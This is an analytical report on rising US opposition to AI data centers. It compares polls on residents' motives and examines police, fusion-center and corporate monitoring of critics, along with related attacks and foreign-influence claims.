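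The complaint came a day before Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting, whose agenda included a motion on human rights due diligence. The same day, Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced that a coalition of legal groups had sent Microsoft a second warning about its remaining contracts.

### Did the affair change what gets built?

There is no evidence that the controversy over Israeli military surveillance changed a decision on building a data center in the Netherlands or Ireland. Microsoft announced the next phase of its Middenmeer campus on September 10, 2025, the day before the motion to suspend it, and went ahead with the project. Microsoft (2026) describes a well-attended information evening for residents that December, with booths on traffic, construction, sustainability and jobs. In February 2026 an alderman from the municipality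 of Hollands Kroon attended the planting of the first trees. This is the developer's own account and may omit awkward questions, but a halt to the project would have been hard to conceal.

Dutch News' *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (2026) reports that Geef Tegengas, the group that climbed onto the roof at Middenmeer, demonstrated in summer 2026 against another Microsoft project, in the Sloterdijk area, as did the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It is unclear whether surveillance was among their reasons.

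Other opponents in Amsterdam raised concerns about space, electricity and local benefit. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, complained that Microsoft was getting three 85-meter towers while people looking for homes and businesses waited for space and grid connections. Residents fighting a separate data center that the US company Equinix plans to build in the southeast of the city say it would bring the neighborhood no benefit. At full size it would use nearly as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households. Amsterdam stopped accepting new data centers in 2025, but Equinix had already applied, and the city says revoking the permit would expose it to legal action and penalties.

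## Why Americans oppose data centers and how much surveillance counts

Most Americans who take a side on a data center in their area now oppose it. When opponents give reasons in their own words, they mostly mention water, electricity and pollution. At most about 9 percent of adults both oppose a local data center and give a reason that might involve privacy. That figure could understate concern about privacy if some opponents distrust the AI industry as a whole, including what it does with their data, but mention water because it is easier to explain.

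### How fast opposition grew

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers three surveys of registered voters over 13 months. The table gives the percentage who opposed building data centers in each place.

| Where | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 14 | 42 | 53 |
| In the voter's local area | 26 | 52 | 65 |
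| On property near the voter's home | 40 | 64 | 73–74 |

Many of the first poll answers were probably reactions to an unfamiliar subject, because early in 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers in their communities.

Opposition to building data centers across the country rose by 39 points, as much as opposition to local ones. Noise can't explain why voters object to distant data centers, so part of the increase must have another source, such as national worries about electricity prices or dislike of AI. Still, in April 2026, opposition to a data center near the voter's home was about 20 points higher than opposition to building them across the country.

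The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months of 2026. Adults under 30 were the most opposed, at 70 percent, although young people are usually the most open to new technology.

### Why the polls disagree

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put local opposition at 71 percent in March 2026, including 48 percent strongly opposed. Two months later, the consulting firm Milltown Partners found only 34 percent opposed, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. In August, the research firm Public First found 46 percent opposed, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). A November 2025 YouGov poll for a Harvard survey researcher found 32 percent opposed, according to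 Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

| Poll | Opposed | In favor | Opposed, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard/YouGov, November 2025 | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup, March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners, May 2026 | 34% | 38% | 47% |
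| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% |
| Public First, August 2026 | 46% | 26% | 64% |

Gallup and Annenberg surveyed people at about the same time in the spring, but their results were 22 points apart, mainly because they offered different answer choices. Gallup offered two answers in favor and two opposed. Annenberg also let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed a data center. Among people who took a side, the two surveys' results are almost identical.

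Milltown's low figure is harder to explain. Milltown asked about a data center near the respondent's home, wording that raises opposition in Change Research's surveys. It oversampled voters in five states with current projects, but four of those are in the South and Midwest, where Gallup found the most opposition. Milltown advises leading AI companies, which would welcome a low figure, but the same survey also found that voters favored a moratorium on new data centers by 49 percent to 16.

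Public First listed a new data center among ten kinds of local development, without mentioning AI, and data centers had the least support. Power plants were the next least popular, with 35 percent in support and 33 percent opposed.

Some of these opinions are also unsettled. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez 2026) describes a survey of 2,187 people that YouGov conducted for the California Institute of Technology in March. YouGov asked respondents about a national ban on data centers, then asked those who didn't support it about a state ban, and those who supported neither about a county ban. Fifty-two percent supported a ban at some level. YouGov then asked everyone about a proposed data center in their county, and 32 percent supported it. About 10 percent of the sample supported both a ban and the data center.

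Public First also compared 15 countries. Americans were the least in favor of data centers, according to BizPac Review's *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026), while Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) names Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Indonesia as the most supportive. Data centers need power and water in all of these countries, so those demands cannot be the whole explanation, although few countries are building as many data centers as the United States. The extent of state surveillance doesn't explain the pattern either, since Vietnam is a one-party state that monitors its citizens closely. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) attributes a large part of the American difference to Democrats.

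### What opponents say in their own words

In April 2026 Gallup asked people, in an open-ended question, why they favored or opposed a local data center. Half of the opponents mentioned its use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent naming energy. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 22 percent mentioned quality of life, 20 percent their cost of living and 16 percent pollution. Gallup says most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI. According to Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*, 14 percent of opponents had negative views of AI in general, and 13 percent had specific concerns such as misuse, ethics and privacy, or relying on AI too much.

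At most 13 percent of opponents, therefore, cited privacy. Since 71 percent of adults oppose a local data center, that is at most about 9 percent of all adults (0.13 × 0.71). The figure is approximate because Gallup measured opposition by telephone in March and collected the reasons online a month later. The share who had state surveillance in mind must be smaller, since the same category includes people worried about cheating, misuse by criminals or companies collecting their data. Even if all the opponents in both AI categories had been thinking of surveillance, and nobody had been counted twice, they would make up about 19 percent of adults.

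In another survey, the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia asked more than 3,200 adults to explain their views on data centers. In its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". Other common words included "power", "pollution", "noise" and "jobs". None of these words refers to privacy or the government. When Change Research invited voters to comment in March 2025, nearly a third of the substantive replies mentioned energy demand.

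Open-ended answers can understate how common a fear is. Respondents usually write a sentence or two about whatever comes to mind first, which may be something they just saw in the news. People who worry about government surveillance may also avoid telling a pollster, just as a quarter of YouGov's respondents in June had decided against posting something because the government might see it. But many people in that survey said they feared surveillance, so reluctance is unlikely to hide a large group.

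### Lists that leave surveillance out

Surveys with fixed lists of answers might have found more concern about surveillance, but most of the lists do not include it. Clark and colleagues asked people to name their biggest *environmental* concern about data centers. More than 45 percent chose electricity use, 27 percent water, 12 percent groundwater contamination and 5 percent noise. Clark and colleagues conclude that electricity is the public's biggest concern, but respondents who most feared a government database could not say so.

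In January 2026, Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs, nearby residents' quality of life, local jobs and local tax revenue. UVA researchers listed five factors that might shape people's views, of which "AI development" comes closest to surveillance. Nearly 80 percent of both supporters and opponents said all five had influenced them, so the answers hardly distinguish one motive from another.

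For *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked Americans how AI would affect 14 areas of life. They were most negative about their data privacy, with a net score of −50 points, slightly worse than jobs in the United States. In a separate exercise, the firm showed people pairs of concerns about data centers and recorded how often they picked each one. People picked higher utility bills in 64 percent of its pairings and the weakest of the 11 concerns in half. Privacy was not among the 11, so the results don't show how it compares with the others. Blue Rose did the research with America Is All In, a climate coalition, which may be why energy and pollution feature so heavily.

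Many people would probably choose surveillance if pollsters added it to such lists. Annenberg found that 69 percent of respondents expect AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, while only 6 percent expect a positive one. But choosing surveillance from a list would not show that the concern had made them oppose a data center. A split-sample experiment telling only half the respondents that immigration agents would use the data center would be more informative.

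### When the government is the user

Public First came closest to that experiment in its August poll, when it asked 2,007 adults whether America should build more data centers for various purposes.

| Purpose | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking, video streaming, photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Storing government data | 37% | 26% |
| Training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Data centers for the government were somewhat less popular than those for banking and streaming, but more popular than those for AI, so government use alone does not seem to put many people off. However, "storing government data" could mean tax returns or weather records, and few people would read it as tracking phones. The result therefore does not show how Americans would react to a data center used for surveillance.

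A dispute in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, involves a known government user. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, planned a $1.25 billion computing center there. Opponents objected to its power and water use, as data center opponents do elsewhere, and also to hosting computers for weapons research. The university answered that the center would not manufacture weapons, which did not address the complaint about research. The case is an example of the direct-use route, but the opponents' main objection to the laboratory was to nuclear weapons. It is therefore evidence of moral and political opposition to a government project, and only weak evidence about surveillance.

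Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, close to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so suspicion of the government should motivate opposition there if it does anywhere. But Data & Society's *Situating Virginia's Data Center Alley in a New Era of Tech Power* observes that the broad coalition fighting the industry has not necessarily agreed on what the data centers are doing. Its members can work together against power lines and rezoning without settling that question, and some may work for those agencies.

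### Local costs

Americans who oppose data centers most often cite physical and economic effects, and other evidence suggests that these reasons are sincere. Gallup found that 78 percent of adults who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who did not. The gap was much smaller for worry about the availability and cost of energy, at 73 percent compared with 65 percent.

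The Harvard poll tried to separate these motives. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government, asked 1,000 people how a large facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life in their area. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who expected it to raise them. This link shrank by about half when he accounted for the other beliefs. The expected effect on quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor.

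"Quality of life" may cover almost anything a person dislikes about a project, so the finding is compatible with motives other than noise and traffic. For example, a resident who distrusts Amazon or the government may expect life near a data center to be unpleasant. Ansolabehere's comparison between facilities is more informative. On a scale from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, data centers scored 0.51, above petrochemical plants at 0.37 and below car factories at 0.57. He concluded that people judged data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. But that was in November 2025, and much of the increase in opposition came later.

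UVA's June 2026 survey asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would persuade them. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. A person who would accept $10,000 sees the data center as a burden that money can offset. Those who wanted more than $1 million may object on principle, though they might accept less if actually offered it.

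### Distrust of AI and Big Tech

Many researchers think people oppose data centers largely because the buildings symbolize other things they fear. Bernard Koch, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, told the Arizona Daily Star (2026) that data centers and Flock cameras are "a proxy" for distaste for Big Tech, "surveillance capitalism" and the automation of jobs. David Karol, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, agreed that hostility to technology companies is "part of the story" but said most of the concern was not about "abstract attitudes about AI".

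Milltown's researchers favored Koch's view because only 8 percent of the opponents in their survey knew of a data center near their home. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did. This evidence is weaker than it appears. Most people do not live near a data center, so most opponents would not either, even if they all cared only about water. The survey asked respondents to imagine a data center near their home, so they could object to its local effects without living near one.

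#### The University of Virginia experiment

UVA's National Security Institute tested the idea with an experiment, which Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, describes. The researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to judge one of four facilities within 10 miles of their home:

- **Distribution warehouses** also bring a technology giant to mind, Amazon, but they employ many people.
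- **Nuclear power plants** carry obvious risks without being associated with Big Tech.
- **Landfills** are unpleasant but necessary.
- **Data centers** share features with each of these.

People liked warehouses most and landfills least, and they opposed data centers more than nuclear plants. They estimated how much the facility would benefit themselves, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centers ranked lowest for local benefits, but people expected them to help the country almost as much as nuclear plants would. Data centers were the only facilities whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. One in three people who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favorably. Among people who judged a data center, 15 percent mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those were skeptical. People also thought data center developers were the most likely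 of the four to break promises and hurt the community to get ahead.

The UVA National Security Institute argues in *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people who evaluate data centers are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Maura Austin, one of the researchers, is more tentative in Kutner (2026), *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*: "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

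A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well. Whether people would accept a facility depended heavily on the benefits they expected for the town, and they expected few from a data center. Warehouses were the most welcome of the four facilities even though they remind people of Amazon, so an association with Big Tech is not enough to turn people against a building that brings jobs. The lack of local benefits may also explain the low opinion of data center developers, since people tend to distrust a company that takes land and electricity and employs almost nobody. The facilities also differ in several ways, and random assignment cannot show which difference mattered. With only about 200 people in each group, a gap of less than 10 points between two groups could be due to chance. Cole's summary lists distrust of the federal government as one of the causes, but the experiment did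 not test this because it did not vary who would use the data center.

#### Safety rules and clean power

The AI Policy Institute, which does polling and research on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and reported the results in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). Without AI-specific rules, 57 percent would block a local data center and 21 percent would allow it. With "safety guardrails" attached, 38 percent would block it and 47 percent would allow it. When asked to choose between the two versions, 74 percent preferred the one with rules and 6 percent preferred the one without.

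The 19-point drop shows that some opponents do have AI in mind, since rules on AI should not have swayed people who cared only about water and noise. But the institute's announcement does not list the guardrails. They might have concerned surveillance, dangerous weapons or children's chatbots, and respondents could imagine whatever reassured them most. The phrase "no AI-specific rules" in the first version could also have alarmed respondents, raising the level of opposition from which the drop was measured.

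Blue Rose's survey found 47 percent opposed to a data center near their community if fossil fuels powered it, and 28 percent if wind or solar did. That 19-point drop equals the one produced by a promise about AI safety, although the two surveys started from different levels of opposition. Many people seem open to a data center on better terms, whatever those terms cover. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) also suggests this. When Morning Consult offered 2,202 voters a middle position in July, 42 percent said that data centers provide benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules protecting residents. Another 29 percent said that communities should limit construction, and 14 percent wanted communities to support it.

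These results count against the purest version of the symbolic route, in which opponents do not believe any promise about a data center. But poll respondents can assume that the rules exist and that someone enforces them, while residents at a hearing have to decide whether to believe the developer.

#### Flat views of AI, rising opposition to data centers

Annenberg's surveys are the best evidence that opposition to data centers reflects more than dislike of AI. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, a statistically insignificant change, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about two thirds. If dislike of AI had driven the increase, dislike of AI should have grown too.

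People's experience with AI also affects their opinion of AI more than their opinion of local data centers. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But 64 percent of non-users and 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data center.

Public First's data seem to contradict this, since people who thought AI was bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers, and the gap was wider than for other kinds of development. The two findings can both be true, because attitudes to AI may help determine who opposes data centers while something else explains why opposition grew. Alternatively, people who had disliked AI for years may have learned only in 2026 that data centers were the part of it they could block. Opposition would then have risen fastest among people who already viewed AI negatively,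 which Annenberg could check if it interviewed some of the same people in both surveys.

A wording test by Change Research suggests that most voters now think of AI when they hear "data center", even if the question doesn't mention it. In April it told some voters that data centers power technologies such as artificial intelligence and told others only that they store information and process data. Opposition to building them nationally was 55 percent in the first group and 51 percent in the second. With about 1,350 people in each group, that gap is barely outside the margin of error, and the differences on local construction were minimal. In the Public First poll, by contrast, data centers gained support when the question described a different use for them, such as online banking.

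Surveillance may contribute to this distrust. Blue Rose's respondents trusted Big Tech companies least to protect communities from the effects of data centers, picking them only 26 percent of the time. They picked government agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency 72 percent of the time, more than any other group. The question mentioned water and air quality, which favors an environmental agency, and people may trust inspectors while fearing the police. Still, this trust in a federal agency suggests that the public does not see data centers mainly as tools of the federal government.

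### Anger at secrecy

Secrecy can turn people against a project whatever they think of AI. Gizmodo's *The One Big Issue That Connects the Data Center and Flock Backlash* describes developers who had city council members sign non-disclosure agreements, which kept the members from telling constituents about projects. Residents felt betrayed, especially because they tend to know local politicians personally. In Memphis, where Elon Musk's SpaceXAI operates three data centers, resident Raneem Imam came to a council meeting to support a moratorium and told a reporter she was "feeling very voiceless".

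In Blue Rose's exercise, the complaint that officials often approve data centers "without meaningful input from local residents" won 58 percent of its pairings, a higher share than concerns about air pollution or the loss of land for housing. Gensler's *Empowering Communities with Data Center Design* concludes, from a survey of more than 200 residents in several counties, that a lack of engagement and transparency is the most common cause of resistance. The sample is small, and Gensler is an architecture firm that recommends better design and communication as the remedy, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* draws on the views of 100 swing voters and likewise found that they did not trust technology companies or government to protect their interests.

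Secrecy explains the intensity of local campaigns better than it explains national opinion. Forty-three percent of Blue Rose's respondents had heard nothing about data center construction in their own community, so they could not have been reacting to secrecy about a local project. A resident who has just discovered a confidentiality agreement is far more likely than they are to attend a hearing. The hypothesis that early disclosure reduces opposition is plausible, but testing it requires evidence from comparable projects, some announced openly and others not.

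Zhang and Siddiki write in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that residents of northern Virginia, who have lived beside data centers for many years, are resisting new ones. They want more say over data centers and have specific preferences for how to regulate them.

### Misinformation

Some supporters of data centers think the public is wrong. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Panic! At the Data Center*, blames "misinformation and social panic" for the opposition and points to Loudoun County in Virginia, which is full of data centers and among the richest counties in the country. Another Washington Examiner article cites a poll by the energy news outlet Heatmap, in which Americans were more likely to support a coal plant near them than an AI data center. Coal plants emit far more pollution, so that preference is hard to defend on environmental grounds.

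Some evidence suggests that facts change minds. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that after voters were told that data centers recycle water, 33 percent became more supportive and 13 percent less. The think tank calls this a net shift of 20 points, but more than half of voters became neither more nor less supportive, and someone can become "more supportive" and remain opposed. The statement was also one-sided, and not every data center recycles its water. Clark and colleagues think that misleading early reports may have exaggerated the concern about water, but that people are right to worry about electricity.

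Opposition to data centers has grown in Virginia, the state with the most experience of the industry, as it has elsewhere, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause. In a poll of Virginia voters cited by The Spokesman-Review, 69 percent were comfortable with a new data center in their community in 2023, but only 35 percent were when pollsters repeated the question. Some of these voters probably believed false claims, but others had seen new power lines, and better information would not change that.

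Correcting errors would also not resolve the disagreement about values. Gizmodo notes that residents who learn that a data center uses less water than they had thought may still not want it to draw on their lake. Similarly, if a company proved that none of its current tenants works for the police, residents could still ask who will rent the servers next year.

### Did Flock and data centers provoke the same backlash?

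Gizmodo argues that distrust connects opposition to Flock's cameras with opposition to data centers. In both cases, people feel that companies are invading their space and that officials who ignore public objections are "on the take". The two movements grew in the same months, attracted both conservatives and progressives, and relied on bringing crowds to council meetings.

But people give different reasons for joining them. Flock's opponents cite police tracking and misuse, while data center opponents cite water and power. Thomas Kahn of American University, who studies Congress, told the Arizona Daily Star that Americans were agreeing "for totally different reasons".

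The overlap may be greater among activists than among the public. An organizer who has learned how to request records about cameras can use the same skill to oppose a data center, and a resident who distrusts the council after one secret contract will examine the next one more closely. Some people explicitly connect the two issues, like the West Texas opponent of data centers who saw the cameras as a partnership between the government and Big Tech. To find out how common his view is, a pollster would have to ask the same people about cameras and data centers. If fear of surveillance connects the issues, people who oppose the cameras should be more opposed to data centers than people of the same party and age with similar views on the environment.

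## Police monitoring of data center opponents

In May 2026, WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, which are offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Some of the documents treated anger at AI and data centers as a possible source of terrorism. In this case, the surveillance began after the opposition did, and people who had complained to their county about water and electricity now had reason to think the police were monitoring them.

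### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, which summarizes WIRED's findings, notes that the label "anti-tech violent extremism" appears in none of the reports on domestic extremism that DHS and the FBI have published. Analysts at the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote that AI could cause chaos within five years and "fuel large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest", especially in big cities.

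The documents cover very different kinds of conduct. The New York bureau described the arrest and trial of the alleged leader of a group that has extreme views about AI and that investigators have linked to several murders. A company that monitors social media for the authorities reported on an online chat server where people called for violence against technology executives and power plants, according to Riethmüller in *Internal documents*. But fusion centers also reported on town halls, budget committee meetings and school meetings where residents criticized data centers or technology. One security report flagged a nonprofit's informational video about the harms of data centers.

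An analyst can have an innocent reason to note a crowded hearing, since police may have to manage the crowd. The problem is sharing that note under a terrorism label with agencies that know nothing about the meeting. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that agencies have long treated protest, or merely strong opinions, as a precursor to violence. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* also quotes him calling suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" because they often describe vague or innocent behavior. The same article quotes a fusion center in western Pennsylvania that listed foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists among those who might target data centers, a forecast so broad that almost any incident would fit it.

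The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people "who commit or intend to commit violence and criminal activity" that breaks federal law or threatens national security. Even if this is true, it may not explain the documents, because an analyst can circulate a report on a town hall without investigating anyone who spoke there.

### The Philadelphia alert

The best-documented case is an alert apparently produced on December 4, 2025 by the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) published the alert on June 1. The center's analysts wrote that "domestic violent extremists", a term that covers both white supremacists and anarchists, were probably interested in attacking data centers physically or by hacking. They sent the alert through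 the national network of fusion centers.

The evidence was mostly online comments. One person wanted to "burn down" data centers, and users of an anti-capitalist blog and other sites discussed sabotage, including visiting data centers while carrying explosives. The analysts also cited a Facebook meme and references to an anti-robot movement in the science fiction novel *Dune*. They acknowledged having no specific information about plans to attack a data center near Philadelphia, and gave their assessment "medium confidence", which in intelligence writing usually means that the information is plausible but thin. They still described "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk and warned that three planned data centers in the region could attract protests.

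US law distinguishes between the kinds of speech that the alert grouped together. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment has protected even calls for violence unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. It does not protect serious threats against particular people. Writing that data centers should burn is therefore usually legal, and posting a meme is more clearly so. Police may read all of these posts without a warrant, so the First Amendment restricts arrests far more than monitoring.

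Sgt. Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, would not discuss the alert or say whether the monitoring continued. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media*) that the center routinely analyzes public information about possible threats to infrastructure, events and businesses. He said its assessments are meant to keep agencies informed and do not treat lawful activity or protected speech as a crime. This is a fair defense of reading a post about explosives, but it does not explain why protest should count as an indicator of extremism.

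Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, called the alert an attempt "to demonize community opposition" to data centers. Pennsylvania has monitored advocacy groups before. In 2010, Governor Ed Rendell apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on such groups, including opponents of fracking. Fusion centers have also circulated briefings on opponents of Flock's cameras. 404 Media obtained several about a national week of action that consisted mostly of public meetings and protests.

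### Attacks and threats

Some of the violence that analysts feared happened. Authorities allege that at about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he had written about AI's risk to humanity and had traveled to the city intending to kill Altman. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists additional federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of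 throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details about the man's mental health emerged.

Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman who supported a data center project, told police that someone had fired 13 shots through his door and left a note reading "No data centers". Police had arrested no one by late May. In *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*, Boguslaw and Klippenstein (2026) report that the attack seems to have prompted an intelligence report by the Capitol Police, who protect Congress. The force's new intelligence bureau warned that an angry public could endanger legislators, and it was monitoring social media posts critical of data centers.

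Altman's and Gibson's homes are a different kind of target from the data centers that the Philadelphia analysts wrote about some four months before the San Francisco attack. Property attacks are still a reasonable worry. In 2025, people set fires and fired shots at Tesla dealerships across the United States, injuring no one. A police intelligence report from that March, quoted by The Intercept (2025), described most anti-Tesla events as "peaceful and protected under the First Amendment" before warning that violent people might exploit them. The Philadelphia alert would have been easier to defend if it had also distinguished peaceful protest from violence.

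Researchers of extremism also see a growing danger. GNET, a research network that studies how extremists use technology, warns of it in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). Others partly blame the industry, arguing that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate, as Combs reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026).

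Criticism of data centers is not a useful warning sign of violence. If a million Americans posted angrily about data centers and 100 of them would ever attack someone, an analyst reading the posts would find 9,999 harmless people for every dangerous one. Specific details, such as a named target, a date or a weapon, narrow the search greatly. Attendance at a budget meeting hardly narrows it, since most of the public opposes having a data center nearby. The man accused of attacking Altman had expressed a fear about AI that many peaceful people share, so the opinion alone would not have singled him out.

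### Did the police use AI?

Nothing published about the Philadelphia alert shows that AI was used to compile it. The alert lists online news articles, a journal article and DHS reports drawn from public information as its sources, and names no AI tool. An officer could have found the posts with a search engine. Published accounts of the WIRED documents likewise describe what the agencies collected but don't show that software chose it.

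DHS has bought AI tools that monitor social media, and Boguslaw's *Minority Report*, in the magazine Reason, describes documents showing that the FBI sought AI tools to flag people for its watch list. This does not prove that the FBI used such tools on opponents of data centers. Present evidence shows that police monitored people who criticize AI, but not that they used AI to do it.

The clearer evidence that AI is used for monitoring concerns a private company. Boguslaw reported in September that Anthropic uses Samdesk, a risk detection service, for what he describes as AI-powered tracking of protests in real time. Samdesk once gave Anthropic's security staff an hour's notice that organizers had moved a protest forward, and the staff took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Anthropic also tracks "persons of interest" and reports some of them to the police. It reported a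 man who had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man later said he was joking. Anthropic refused to give the police his messages, citing its policy.

Rerouting an executive is ordinary security work, and a company can't reasonably ignore a message about a rifle. But Anthropic had refused in February to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, so reports that it was tracking activists exposed it to a charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic's tracking differs from government surveillance in scale and power, since the company cannot search anyone's phone records or arrest them, though the difference is smaller when it passes names to the police.

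### Selling threat reports

Private intelligence firms sell intelligence on opposition to AI. In The American Prospect, Boguslaw (2026) describes a March 2025 email in which the firm RANE offered a report on "anti-technology sector sentiment" to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity sold and transmitted between states. Kroll, a corporate investigations company, advertises intelligence on activism and public controversy to data center operators. Liferaft, which belongs to the security company Securitas, analyzed thousands of posts about AI executives and data centers and warned of a shift from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric, though any successful local campaign needs coordination. These firms earn money when clients feel threatened, which is a reason to read their warnings skeptically.

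A disputed proposal to designate AI as "critical infrastructure" could bring companies and police closer together. The federal government gives that status to sectors such as dams, nuclear plants and hospitals, and shares security information with their operators. In August, ARI, the advocacy group whose March poll found 76 percent of Americans concerned about AI surveillance, urged the president to add AI. ARI argued that attackers can exploit weaknesses specific to AI, that a flaw in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it, and that other critical sectors increasingly depend on AI.

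Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cites unnamed sources who said that the designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of critics. ARI's published reasons for the designation, hacking and technical failure, are good ones. The sources are predicting how agencies would use the new information-sharing channels, and the fusion center documents make that prediction more plausible. Limiting sharing to cyberattacks and credible threats of violence would address much of the objection.

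### Claims of foreign influence

Some Republicans attributed the opposition to foreign propaganda. In June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI for a briefing on evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026). Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, contrasted the request with a finding that Republicans head 55 percent of the opposition to data centers. China may well spread hostile posts about American AI, but that would not show that it created a movement whose members mostly talk about their own water and bills.

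In September, President Trump called opposition to AI a conspiracy that led back to China. Two days after his first posts, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in "any public activity", including demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reads the warning as aimed at AI's critics, though he acknowledges that it identifies no specific protests. The warning could mislead residents because it makes the law sound broader than it is. The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people who act at the request or under the direction of a foreign government or organization, so a resident does not have to register merely for wanting the same outcome as Beijing.

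### Did the disclosure strengthen opposition?

Writers on the left and the right condemned the monitoring. *Feds Targeting "Anti-Tech Extremism" as AI Backlash Spreads*, in the right-wing magazine The New American, objected that the label put a wide range of beliefs under one threat category. On the left, Hedges (2026), in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'*, described license plate readers, fusion centers and data centers as parts of one system for tracking people. That description is a clear example of the symbolic route from fear to opposition, but it is a commentator's view and offers little evidence of why residents attend hearings.

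The response seems to have been mostly limited to press coverage. Reporters obtained the documents and lawyers criticized them. The House committee's request to the FBI in June was about foreign influence on the opposition and included no demand that the police justify their monitoring. Campaigns against Flock went further because city councils could cancel a contract. A council cannot abolish the national network of fusion centers, although a city can question its own police about what they contribute to it.

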